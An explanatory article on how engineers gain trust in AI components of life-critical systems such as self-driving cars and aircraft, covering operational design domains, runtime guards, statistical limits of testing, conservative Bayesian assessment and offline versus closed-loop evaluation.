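# Trusting AI components in life-critical systems: model quality, engineering process and the evidence for safety

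## What it means to trust a system that contains an AI component

A life-critical system, also called a safety-critical system, is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators, radiation therapy machines and the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers have made some of these systems extremely dependable. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

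Cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants increasingly contain AI components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. To make a pedestrian detector, people draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large set of camera images, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until its output matches the boxes. Hand-written rules never did this job nearly as well. But nobody has written down what the detector should do with each image, so engineers can't check it against a document that states its required behaviour, as they can with ordinary braking software. As the National Academies point out, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. No set of examples covers every possible input, so for the rest engineers rely on the assumption that similar inputs will produce suitably similar outputs. For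 neural networks, that assumption sometimes fails.

Trusting a life-critical system means having good grounds to believe that its failure rate (the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, mile or demand) is low enough in the conditions where people will use it. Trust doesn't require certainty, because no system is perfectly safe, with or without AI. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that context. For example, an airliner and the same aircraft in military service face different limits. A model's accuracy on a set of test images is, on its own, rather weak evidence that a system's failure rate is low enough.

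### Safety belongs to the system in its surroundings

A pedestrian detector can contribute to a death only when it is part of a vehicle on a street with people in it. Software that only gives advice can also become dangerous when someone acts on it, as when a physician follows its suggestion for a radiation dose. Safety engineers therefore start from hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm in its surroundings. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, uses the example of a delivery robot that drives on the pavement. One hazard is that the robot travels too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The detector could cause this, but so could a wrong choice of speed for the surface, a bug in the speed controller or a fault in the brakes. The hazard may not lead to harm, since the pavement ahead may be empty.

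The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. It certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The reason, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, is that the harm software can do occurs in its surroundings, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing those surroundings.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked for decades on the assurance of critical software, say that software-related accidents in modern aircraft have come from faults in the safety requirements, and none from a failure to check that the software met them. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from one sensor. The designers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a single sensor fault.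 A component can therefore do exactly what its specification demands and still contribute to a fatal accident. The good record on checking comes from software that people can read and analyse, and there is little reason to expect it to carry over to neural networks.

An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. *Safety* uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank holding flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable, meaning it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve prevents the pressure from building up, so even thin walls are enough. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls, in that mistakes become rarer but each remaining mistake can do as much harm as before.

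### Ten missed frames

A component's score can be a poor guide to the risk of the system. Suppose that a car's camera delivers ten frames a second and that the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of frames. One missed frame hardly matters, because the next arrives a tenth of a second later. But if the detector misses ten in a row, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres without braking.

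If the misses are independent of one another, like rolls of a die, the probability that ten given frames all fail is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

A fleet that met a million pedestrians a day, with one critical second in each encounter, would see ten misses in a row about once every 270 billion years. Now suppose that all the misses have one cause. The detector finds every pedestrian except those in dark clothing at night, who make up 1% of encounters, and it misses these in every frame. It still misses 1% over all frames, but a miss in the first frame now guarantees a miss in the other nine. The probability of ten misses in a row is therefore the probability of meeting such a pedestrian, 10⁻², and the same fleet would have 10,000 of these encounters a day.

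A test that counts frames gives both detectors the same score. Real detectors presumably lie in between, but even slight dependence between misses makes a long run of them far more likely. If only one miss in a thousand has a persistent cause, the probability of ten in a row is about 10⁻⁵, fifteen orders of magnitude higher than if misses were independent.

The rest of the system affects how many of the 10,000 encounters would end in injury. Lidar, which measures distances with its own laser pulses, does not need street lighting and may well detect a person the first detector misses. A second camera whose detector was trained on the same images probably will not, because the two detectors are likely to fail under the same conditions. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail at once for the same reason. The detector's miss rate also depends on the street. It might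 miss almost nobody under bright city lamps and far more than 1% of people on an unlit country road.

### What can replace "all conditions"

Nobody can meet the demand for a life-critical system that people can trust in literally all conditions. A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, traffic, users, patients and faults it encounters in use, and engineers cannot collect data for every combination of them. Many of these settings are also what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or new diseases keep appearing. A system also cannot get some of the information it would need, such as what is around a corner, where a camera cannot see.

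Learned components are particularly vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The training data may include too few examples of some conditions, for instance if nearly all the pictures of stop signs were taken on clear days. Engineers may have trained the model on simulated scenes, because real examples of rare dangers are hard to get, and the simulation may differ from the road. The mix of cases can also change between training and use. Training usually minimises the average error, which means accepting more errors on rare cases to reduce errors on common ones. A medical imaging model trained at a university hospital can therefore do worse at a hospital for military veterans, where the formerly rare cases are common. Models also learn accidental cues, as in one system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily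 on the snow in the background.

Engineers can replace "all conditions" with stated limits by defining an operational design domain, the set of operating conditions for which they design the system and seek approval. For a car, this might be motorways in daylight and good weather. The system then needs to detect when it is leaving the domain and respond safely. Often the response is to reach a safe state, in which the system no longer poses a danger. Railway signals go to "stop" when the signalling system detects a fault, and a car can usually pull over. An aircraft in flight has no such option, so its designers have to provide for continued flight and a landing.

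A rough sum shows how much rests on each part. Let *r* be the rate of dangerous failures inside the domain, *e* the number of times per hour that the system leaves the domain, *m* the probability that it fails to notice, and *f* the probability that the safe response fails after it has noticed. If one pessimistically counts every unnoticed exit as dangerous, the overall rate is at most

*r* + *e* × (*m* + *f*).

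Suppose a car leaves its domain once in 100 hours, perhaps because of sudden fog, and fails to notice one in 100 of these exits. The unnoticed exits alone add one dangerous event per 10,000 hours, however well the car drives inside its domain.

The probability *m* is hard to reduce. A car can check its position by satellite, but it needs something like a camera to judge fog, and if a learned model interprets the image, the check is subject to the same kinds of error as the driving. Making the check more sensitive also raises more false alarms. Novel objects are even harder to detect. A network trained to tell cars from trucks keeps the features that help it do so, and a strange object may differ from both in a way the network does not represent. Engineers can test a detector by leaving some kinds of object out of training and counting how many of them it flags. This test assumes that those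 objects are representative of the novel objects the system will encounter, which, as the National Academies concede, nobody can check before deployment.

A system can respond to a possible hazard before it is certain what the hazard is. When a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down to gain time and a better view, and it can keep well clear of anything that looks able to move. This caution depends on the model reporting low confidence when it is wrong. If the detector wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence, the car has no reason to slow down.

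### "Safe AI" or "safe use of AI"

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that learned components make mistakes, but they disagree about where most of the effort should go. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers should first try to design the system so that nobody has to trust the AI. They observe that the AI's purpose is seldom safety. In a car, learned image analysis makes adaptive cruise control smoother and blind-spot warnings more sophisticated, while safety depends on lane keeping and collision avoidance. In their simplified example, neither of these needs AI, because the car's sensors can follow a cable under the road surface to keep the lane, and radar or lidar with simple braking rules can prevent collisions. If the AI does something odd, collision avoidance intervenes and the car stops needlessly. The AI's mistakes then affect reliability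 rather than safety, so engineers need much less rigorous evidence about them.

They also think that requiring the AI itself to be safe tends to make it less useful. Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, so engineers would have to use only models whose inner workings they can analyse or control. Engineers could instead discard every output that a simpler checker does not accept, but then the AI can be no more capable than the checker. An independent safety function removes these restrictions. The AI could even keep learning in service, because the safety argument does not depend on what it has learned.

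Some systems have no independent safety function and must rely on a runtime guard, a separate component that checks the AI or the state of the system during operation and can override the AI. The guard has to hand control to an older, proven controller before the system becomes unsafe, which works only if the system changes state slowly enough. Many industrial processes do, but traffic often does not, and Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI may be the only realistic option in autonomous driving. Their example suggests why. Someone would have to lay the cable under every road in the domain, and a rule that brakes for whatever the lidar detects would also brake for a drifting plastic bag, which is hazardous on a busy motorway.

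In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the same side more bluntly, writing that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically provide "little credible assurance". They say engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. They arrange systems on a scale from those that use AI only for perception to those in which it does everything, and they see developers relying more on the model itself the further along the scale a system lies. They concede that a check on perception may itself require perception, so the checker may have to contain AI. They want AI-based checkers to differ in design from whatever they check and to be demonstrably more reliable. That last condition seems to bring back the original problem, because someone must now demonstrate the reliability of a learned component.

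The National Academies conclude in Finding 3-8 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. They say developers must redesign these components to maintain "verified levels of accuracy" throughout the operating domain. They describe a method in which engineers divide the domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain. Engineers set an accuracy target for each scenario, stricter where an error would do more harm, and gather enough training data to reach it. A separate team collects the verification data.

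This is less opposed to "safe use" than it sounds. The same committee expects significant error rates to remain, wants systems to hedge against them, and treats each accuracy target as a trade-off with the cost of catching errors elsewhere in the design. The two positions differ on a system that has a good independent safety function. Winther and Fredriksen would let an unverified model run it, and Finding 3-8 makes no such exception. For a chemical plant with a proven shutdown system, Winther and Fredriksen seem to have the stronger argument. For a car that must recognise a person in order to avoid one, it is hard to see how the designers could escape the National Academies' demand. That demand is hard to meet because somebody has to think of the relevant conditions. If the catalogue contains "pedestrian at night" but not "pedestrian in dark clothing at night", a detector can pass with 99%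 and still fail to detect people in dark clothing.

### The case for better models and more data

Developers of end-to-end driving expect most of the gains in safety to come from the model. In an end-to-end system, one large neural network turns sensor data into driving commands, replacing separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page describes advanced AI for vision and planning as "the only way to achieve a general solution" to self-driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave the reasons in a post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. Programmers cannot easily write down some driving trade-offs, but a network can learn them from data. Elluswamy's example is choosing between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering a visibly empty oncoming lane. Elluswamy also thinks the approach scales to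 the long tail of unusual situations.

Alex Kendall, chief executive of Wayve, which supplies end-to-end driving systems to car makers, made a related case in the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. No training set will ever contain everything a car meets, so a safe driver has to generalise, and Kendall thinks that diverse data from many countries and vehicles teach a network to do so. For example, Wayve's cars slow down in London fog, which Kendall describes as emergent behaviour. This is a serious answer to the problem of the incomplete catalogue, because a network that generalises well might cope with the dark clothing even though nobody had listed it. Kendall is sure that scaling up the present approach without limit would produce a car that can drive anywhere, but adds that unlimited data are neither affordable nor technically feasible.

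Kendall said, "We can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away," and he wants an architecture for which Wayve can make a sound safety case. But he doubts the value of adding hand-written rules to a learned driver, because he thinks the result often combines the worst of both.

Waymo, whose driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, has partly adopted the same approach. The company reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a few large models work better than many small ones, and that it retrains them continually on data from its fleet. But it keeps a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. That layer also uses AI, much as Bloomfield and Rushby would predict. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*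 (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has driven enough miles for this claim to carry weight, but Axios notes that it also has a commercial interest in standards that reward its head start.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made the most specific forecast on the data-first side. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he put the training data needed for safe unsupervised driving at roughly 10 billion miles. By May, according to Carscoops, Tesla's cars had logged 10.03 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, the company's driving software, but customers still had no version they could leave unsupervised. In October Tesla was promising one for the following year, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*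 (2026). This is stronger evidence against Musk's number than against the data-first approach, since the quality of the training may matter more than the mileage. In its notes for version 15 of the software, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla credits a new image-processing network, trained on millions of internet videos, with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions.

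How much a gain of that size improves safety depends on which failures it removes. Suppose the hypothetical detector's misses fall from 1% of frames to 0.04%. If dark clothing at night caused all the misses, the fleet's dangerous encounters would fall from 10,000 a day to 400. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 400 would all occur in those same conditions. If a detector has both scattered and persistent misses, further training might remove mostly the scattered ones. Its score would then rise sharply while the number of dangerous encounters stayed almost the same.

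## How much testing would be enough: the statistical argument

The most direct way to estimate a system's failure rate is to run it and count the dangerous failures. This doesn't require understanding how a neural network works, so in principle it suits learned components as well as any others. Its limitation is the time it takes, because dangerous failures of a life-critical system have to be extremely rare.

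### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without a dangerous failure is

e^(−λ*t*).

If engineers see no failure in *t* hours, they can ask how high λ could be before such a clean record would be surprising. By convention, an outcome is surprising if its probability was below 5%. Setting e^(−λ*t*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives

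*t* = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

To support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours, for example, a system must run for about 3,000 hours without failing. The same formula works for miles or demands. Each failure during the test raises the requirement, to about 4.7/λ after one failure and 6.3/λ after two.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to meet the limit before anyone tested it.

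### Three billion hours

A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems. By the formula, a test would need three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

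Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in another 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

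In practice engineers fix each fault they find, and reliability growth models use the record of past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program is. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which testers had removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

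Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

In experiments, combining several programs written by separate teams and letting them vote improved reliability much less than it would have if the programs failed independently. Teams make similar mistakes, and as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others, so the versions are prone to common-cause failures. Finding out how often all the versions fail together would require testing the combined system for just as long as a single program.

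Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 months. A shutdown system that rarely has to act might come close to this, provided testers can also judge each response quickly. The reliability target can also be lower. Draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. Flight controls and driving software process new data many times a second, so their testing cannot be shortened in this way.

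Ultra-reliable systems may still be possible, but Littlewood and Strigini claim that even if engineers built one, they would not know it was ultra-reliable until it had been in service for a very long time. The excellent record of commercial jets is evidence from long service, and it accumulated after regulators had approved the aircraft on other grounds. For software, those grounds were mainly the quality of the development process.

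### 275 million miles

Cars have a less demanding benchmark than airliners, since human drivers have fatal accidents far more often. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That distance is three divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

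Less severe events are more common, so their rates take fewer miles to measure. The same calculation gives 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Waymo's driverless cars have now covered more than 200 million miles, though their software changed over that distance.

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies during the test, so it is a lower bound. A company will usually want to show that its car is safer than a human driver, and to allow for some deaths during the test. Kalra and Paddock find that if the car's true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, the company needs 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5% improvement, it needs 215 billion. The benchmark also changes, because human driving has become safer since 1994, when the US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million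 miles.

A million cars in service, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would cover 11 billion miles in just over a year. But by then the public would already have been exposed to the risk that testing was meant to measure in advance. Test driving before release cannot determine whether a car is safe enough in terms of fatalities, and Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other kinds of evidence.

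### What the formula takes for granted

The three-over-the-rate formula holds only if the system stays the same, the test conditions match those of later use, failures are independent, and someone notices every failure. All four assumptions are hard to meet for systems with learned components.

Retraining breaks the first assumption. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even in ordinary software, a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. When a programmer changes one line, colleagues can at least study what else depends on it. Retraining a neural network adjusts many of its internal numbers at once, so it can change how the network responds to inputs it used to handle correctly. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours then goes back to zero. Zhao, Robu and colleagues noted in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that a company that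 has a fatal accident during testing will have to redesign its car, which can make the evidence it has collected obsolete.

Distribution shift can invalidate the result even if the software stays the same, for example when the car moves to a new city. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another.

Unnoticed failures have a simple effect on the arithmetic. If testers notice only a fraction *d* of the dangerous failures, the rate they observe is *d*λ, and the requirement grows to

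*t* ≈ 3 / (*d*λ).

If testers notice only half the failures, they need twice as much testing to support the same claim. Road deaths rarely go unrecorded, but a hospital may learn only months later, or never, that a model missed a tumour. Failures are even harder to detect in tests of a single component, because someone has to decide whether each output was right.

The assumption of independence can be the most damaging one, because it makes a long test look more informative than it is. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the probability of a failure can depend on whether the previous test failed. Real failures do tend to cluster, since the conditions that caused one often persist. In the most extreme version of the model, the system either passes every test in a run or fails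 every one, so a million passes are no more informative than the first. The paper's analysis of a nuclear protection system suggests that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. For a car, a thousand miles on one dry motorway are presumably much weaker evidence than a thousand miles on many roads.

### An average over conditions

A single failure rate is an average. If the system spends a share *w*₁ of its time or miles in one set of conditions, where its failure rate is λ₁, a share *w*₂ in another, and so on, the overall rate is

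λ = *w*₁λ₁ + *w*₂λ₂ + … + *w*ₙλₙ,

where the shares add up to 1. A rare condition can be extremely dangerous and barely affect this sum.

Suppose that a car causes one death per 100 million miles in nearly all conditions, which is about the human rate. On unlit country roads in heavy rain, which make up 0.1% of its miles, it causes 100 times as many. The average is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099 deaths per 100 million miles.

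So a hundredfold risk in one condition raises the average by only about 10%. A long test would probably not reveal it either, because 275 million miles of driving would include only 275,000 on such roads, and the car would have about a 76% chance of completing those without a death. To show that the car is as safe there as elsewhere, testers would need about 300 million failure-free miles on those roads alone. Accumulating that many in ordinary driving would take 300 billion miles in total.

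Testers can deliberately drive on the dangerous roads, but they have to know which conditions are dangerous, which brings back the problem of the incomplete catalogue. The overall death rate can also change while the rate in each condition stays the same. If the company starts selling the car in a region where rainy, unlit roads make up 5% of the miles, the overall rate rises to 5.95 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times what it was.

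### Starting with some confidence

The calculations so far treat the system as a black box, but engineers usually know a good deal about it. They have analysed the design, checked parts of the software and run it in simulation, and the calculations ought to take this knowledge into account.

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. The assessor first assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates (the prior), then revises them after the test. Littlewood and Strigini worked this through for an assessor with no prior knowledge. After *t* hours without a failure, such an assessor should give even odds that the system will last another *t* hours. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. An assessor who could test for only 1,000 hours, and wanted even odds of surviving a million,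 would more or less have to believe in those odds before testing began.

A complete prior is hard to defend. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some level, but none for saying how the probability is spread above and below it. When a test produces few failures or none, these arbitrary details strongly affect the result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids them. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, then finds the least favourable prior consistent with it.

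Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND problem. Let *p* be the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out, here the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The engineers aimed for a much lower rate, ε, and the assessor has a confidence of θ, before any road testing, that they achieved it. Many priors fit this description. For a test without failures, the least favourable one gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε, the worst that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's confidence after *n* fatality-free miles that the rate is no higher than *p* is then

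θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε).

In their example the engineers aimed to make the car 100 times safer than human drivers.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as humans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
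| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The figures for 10% and 90% are from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who starts with even odds needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who starts at 90% needs only a quarter as many, 69 million, but those miles raise confidence only to 95%. Most of that confidence comes from evidence gathered before the road test. If that earlier evidence justified only 10% confidence, the same 69 million miles would raise it to just 19%.

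Under this method, no amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to expect anything better.

A death during the test also sharply increases the mileage required by the method of Zhao and colleagues. With one death, their method requires about 1.6 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, whereas the classical formula requires about 435 million. Under the least favourable prior in this case, a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate they consider technically possible, so a death is strong evidence that the car did not meet its goal.

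*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by one of the paper's authors, defends this approach as more realistic than RAND's, since nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. It also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference moves much of the burden of proof to the evidence for θ, which people can at least see and argue about.

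The same method can deal with updates. Suppose a company releases a new version of a car's software after the car has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the earlier miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million fatality-free miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as the first version did. It needs more because the initial 90% confidence concerned only the old version, whose clean record does nothing to reduce the 20% chance that the new one is less safe. The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. For a developer who retrains often, the value of past mileage therefore depends on very strong evidence that each update made nothing worse.

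### Where the confidence could come from

For some software, an assessor can also give a probability that it contains no dangerous faults. Conventional software fails because of mistakes in the program or its design, and a program without such mistakes never fails for that reason, however long it runs. If an assessor is justifiably 99% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, there is at least a 99% chance that a whole fleet will complete its working life without a dangerous failure of that program, a claim that testing alone could never support.

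Setting ε to zero in the formula shows how much testing this kind of confidence saves. For a shutdown system that may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, 90% prior confidence that it has no dangerous fault reduces the number of failure-free demands needed from 30,000 to about 7,500. But for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same prior still leaves 750 million hours of testing, so nearly all the confidence has to come from somewhere other than testing.

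Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on history. Of the similar systems that engineers developed and verified in the same way, what fraction later proved, over long operation, to have no such faults? The assessor should then lower the result somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how long a track record this takes. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

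(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If eight out of eight earlier products succeeded, the estimated probability that the next one will succeed is 90%. If 98 out of 98 succeeded, it is 99%. Each earlier product must have run long enough to show that it succeeded, and must closely resemble the new one. Littlewood and Strigini thought that few development methods had such a record.

A simple guard has the best chance of meeting these conditions. It might bring the car to a safe stop when another part of the system reports a fault. Engineers can write down exactly what it should do, the program is short, and conventional methods can check it thoroughly. Guards with similar jobs have long service records. A prior of 90% for such a guard may well be reasonable.

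A pedestrian detector meets almost none of them. A program is free of faults if it does what its specification requires, but a learned detector's only specification is its training examples. The evidence also suggests that such detectors always make some mistakes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors, and they use such results to justify assuming that a classifier's failure rate can never be zero. So the probability that a detector is free of faults is effectively zero.

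Offline tests give little support even for the weaker claim that the detector's rate of dangerous errors is very low. If a model made no mistakes on a million independent test images, the three-over-the-rate formula would only support an error rate below three per million images. The argument from similar products is also weak, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two neural networks are when they have the same design but different training data.

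Confidence in a guard does not automatically justify confidence in the car. The guard may meet its specification perfectly while the specification omits a danger. Zhao and colleagues note that retraining the driving model also changes which mistakes the guard has to catch. A guard that stopped nearly every dangerous action of last year's model could miss a new kind of error in this year's, even if its own code is unchanged. The 90% in their example refers to the whole car, so to justify it a developer needs evidence that the guard works and that it covers almost everything the model might do wrong.

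### What the logs leave out

All these methods depend on an accurate record of what happened, and operating records often contain less detail than an assessor would like. Salako and Muhammad examined how this affects conservative Bayesian inference. Their example is a monitor that checks each action a car's driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there was no danger (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous action (a missed danger). A log may record that the monitor failed without recording which kind of failure occurred.

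The missing detail makes no difference if the monitor never fails, but it can matter enormously after a single failure. In one calculation, the assessor begins 90% sure that the monitor errs in at most about one in ten billion decisions. The monitor then makes some 900 billion correct decisions before its first error. An assessor who doesn't know what kind of error it was would conclude that roughly ten billion further correct decisions restore the lost confidence, while one who does know would ask for about ten trillion, a thousand times as many.

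An assessor who knows which kind of error occurred is harder to satisfy than one who knows only that a failure occurred. Suppose the error was a false alarm. A monitor that meets its target might fail mostly by missing dangers and produce almost no false alarms, so seeing one counts heavily against the idea that this monitor meets its target. The less-informed assessor cannot take this possibility into account. If the better-informed assessor has no evidence that a good monitor makes at least a few errors of each kind, no finite amount of correct operation restores confidence.

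These are worst cases, and most reasonable priors would give less extreme numbers. But an assessor who applies a method designed to be cautious to coarse data will naturally assume that the result is cautious too, and it may not be. When the types of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the least favourable answer. It is better to record the type of each failure when it occurs, along with the software version and the operating conditions.

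It can be difficult to record correctly whether a monitor was right to brake. When it brakes and nothing happens, there may have been no danger, or the braking may have prevented a crash. To tell which, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually in a simulation, which may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that these events are labelled correctly, and they apply only while the software and its surroundings stay the same.

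They also considered an assessor who is not quite sure that the monitor's decisions are independent of one another. As correct decisions accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first, then falls toward zero. A reliable monitor would produce a very long run without failures, but so would an unreliable one if the car had been driving in easy conditions all that time.

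## Controlled tests: the model alone and the model in use

Engineers can't choose the mix of easy and hard conditions in operating records, but in a controlled test they set the conditions themselves, so they can send a car towards the same dark crossing as often as they like. The cheapest kind is an offline test, which runs a model on stored data and compares its outputs with the right answers. The outputs don't affect what the model sees next, so engineers can test every new version on the same images overnight. In a closed-loop test, the outputs act on a real or simulated system and so change what the model sees next. Closed-loop tests cost more and take longer, but they come much closer to measuring safety. Developers would like to rely mostly on offline tests, which makes sense only if good offline results predict good closed-loop results.

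### Steering error and driving

At 50 km/h, a car that points one degree too far to the left drifts about 24 centimetres sideways every second. An offline test barely detects this. It compares the steering angle the model proposes for a recorded image with the human driver's. The next image comes from the human's drive, in which the car is still in the middle of its lane, so the drift never builds up. In a closed-loop test, in which the model steers the car, the car is about a metre off course after four seconds. Its camera then shows a view that rarely occurs in recordings of good driving, so the model may never have learned how to recover.

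In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues tested how well a network's offline error, measured on recorded images, predicts its driving. They trained 45 neural networks to steer through a simulated town, varying the training data, network depth and training method. Each network then attempted 25 routes in a second town, in weather that was not in its training data. Among the half with the lowest offline error, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of routes completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two networks had about the same offline error, yet one completed most of its routes and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A single large mistake in a bend can end a drive while barely changing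 an average over hundreds of thousands of images.

Better test data raised the correlation to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from two cameras angled to the sides, which resemble the view from a car that has strayed. A better error measure also helped. In 12 comparisons, the network with the lowest squared error drove best six times, while the network whose error least often exceeded a tenth of the correct angle drove best ten times.

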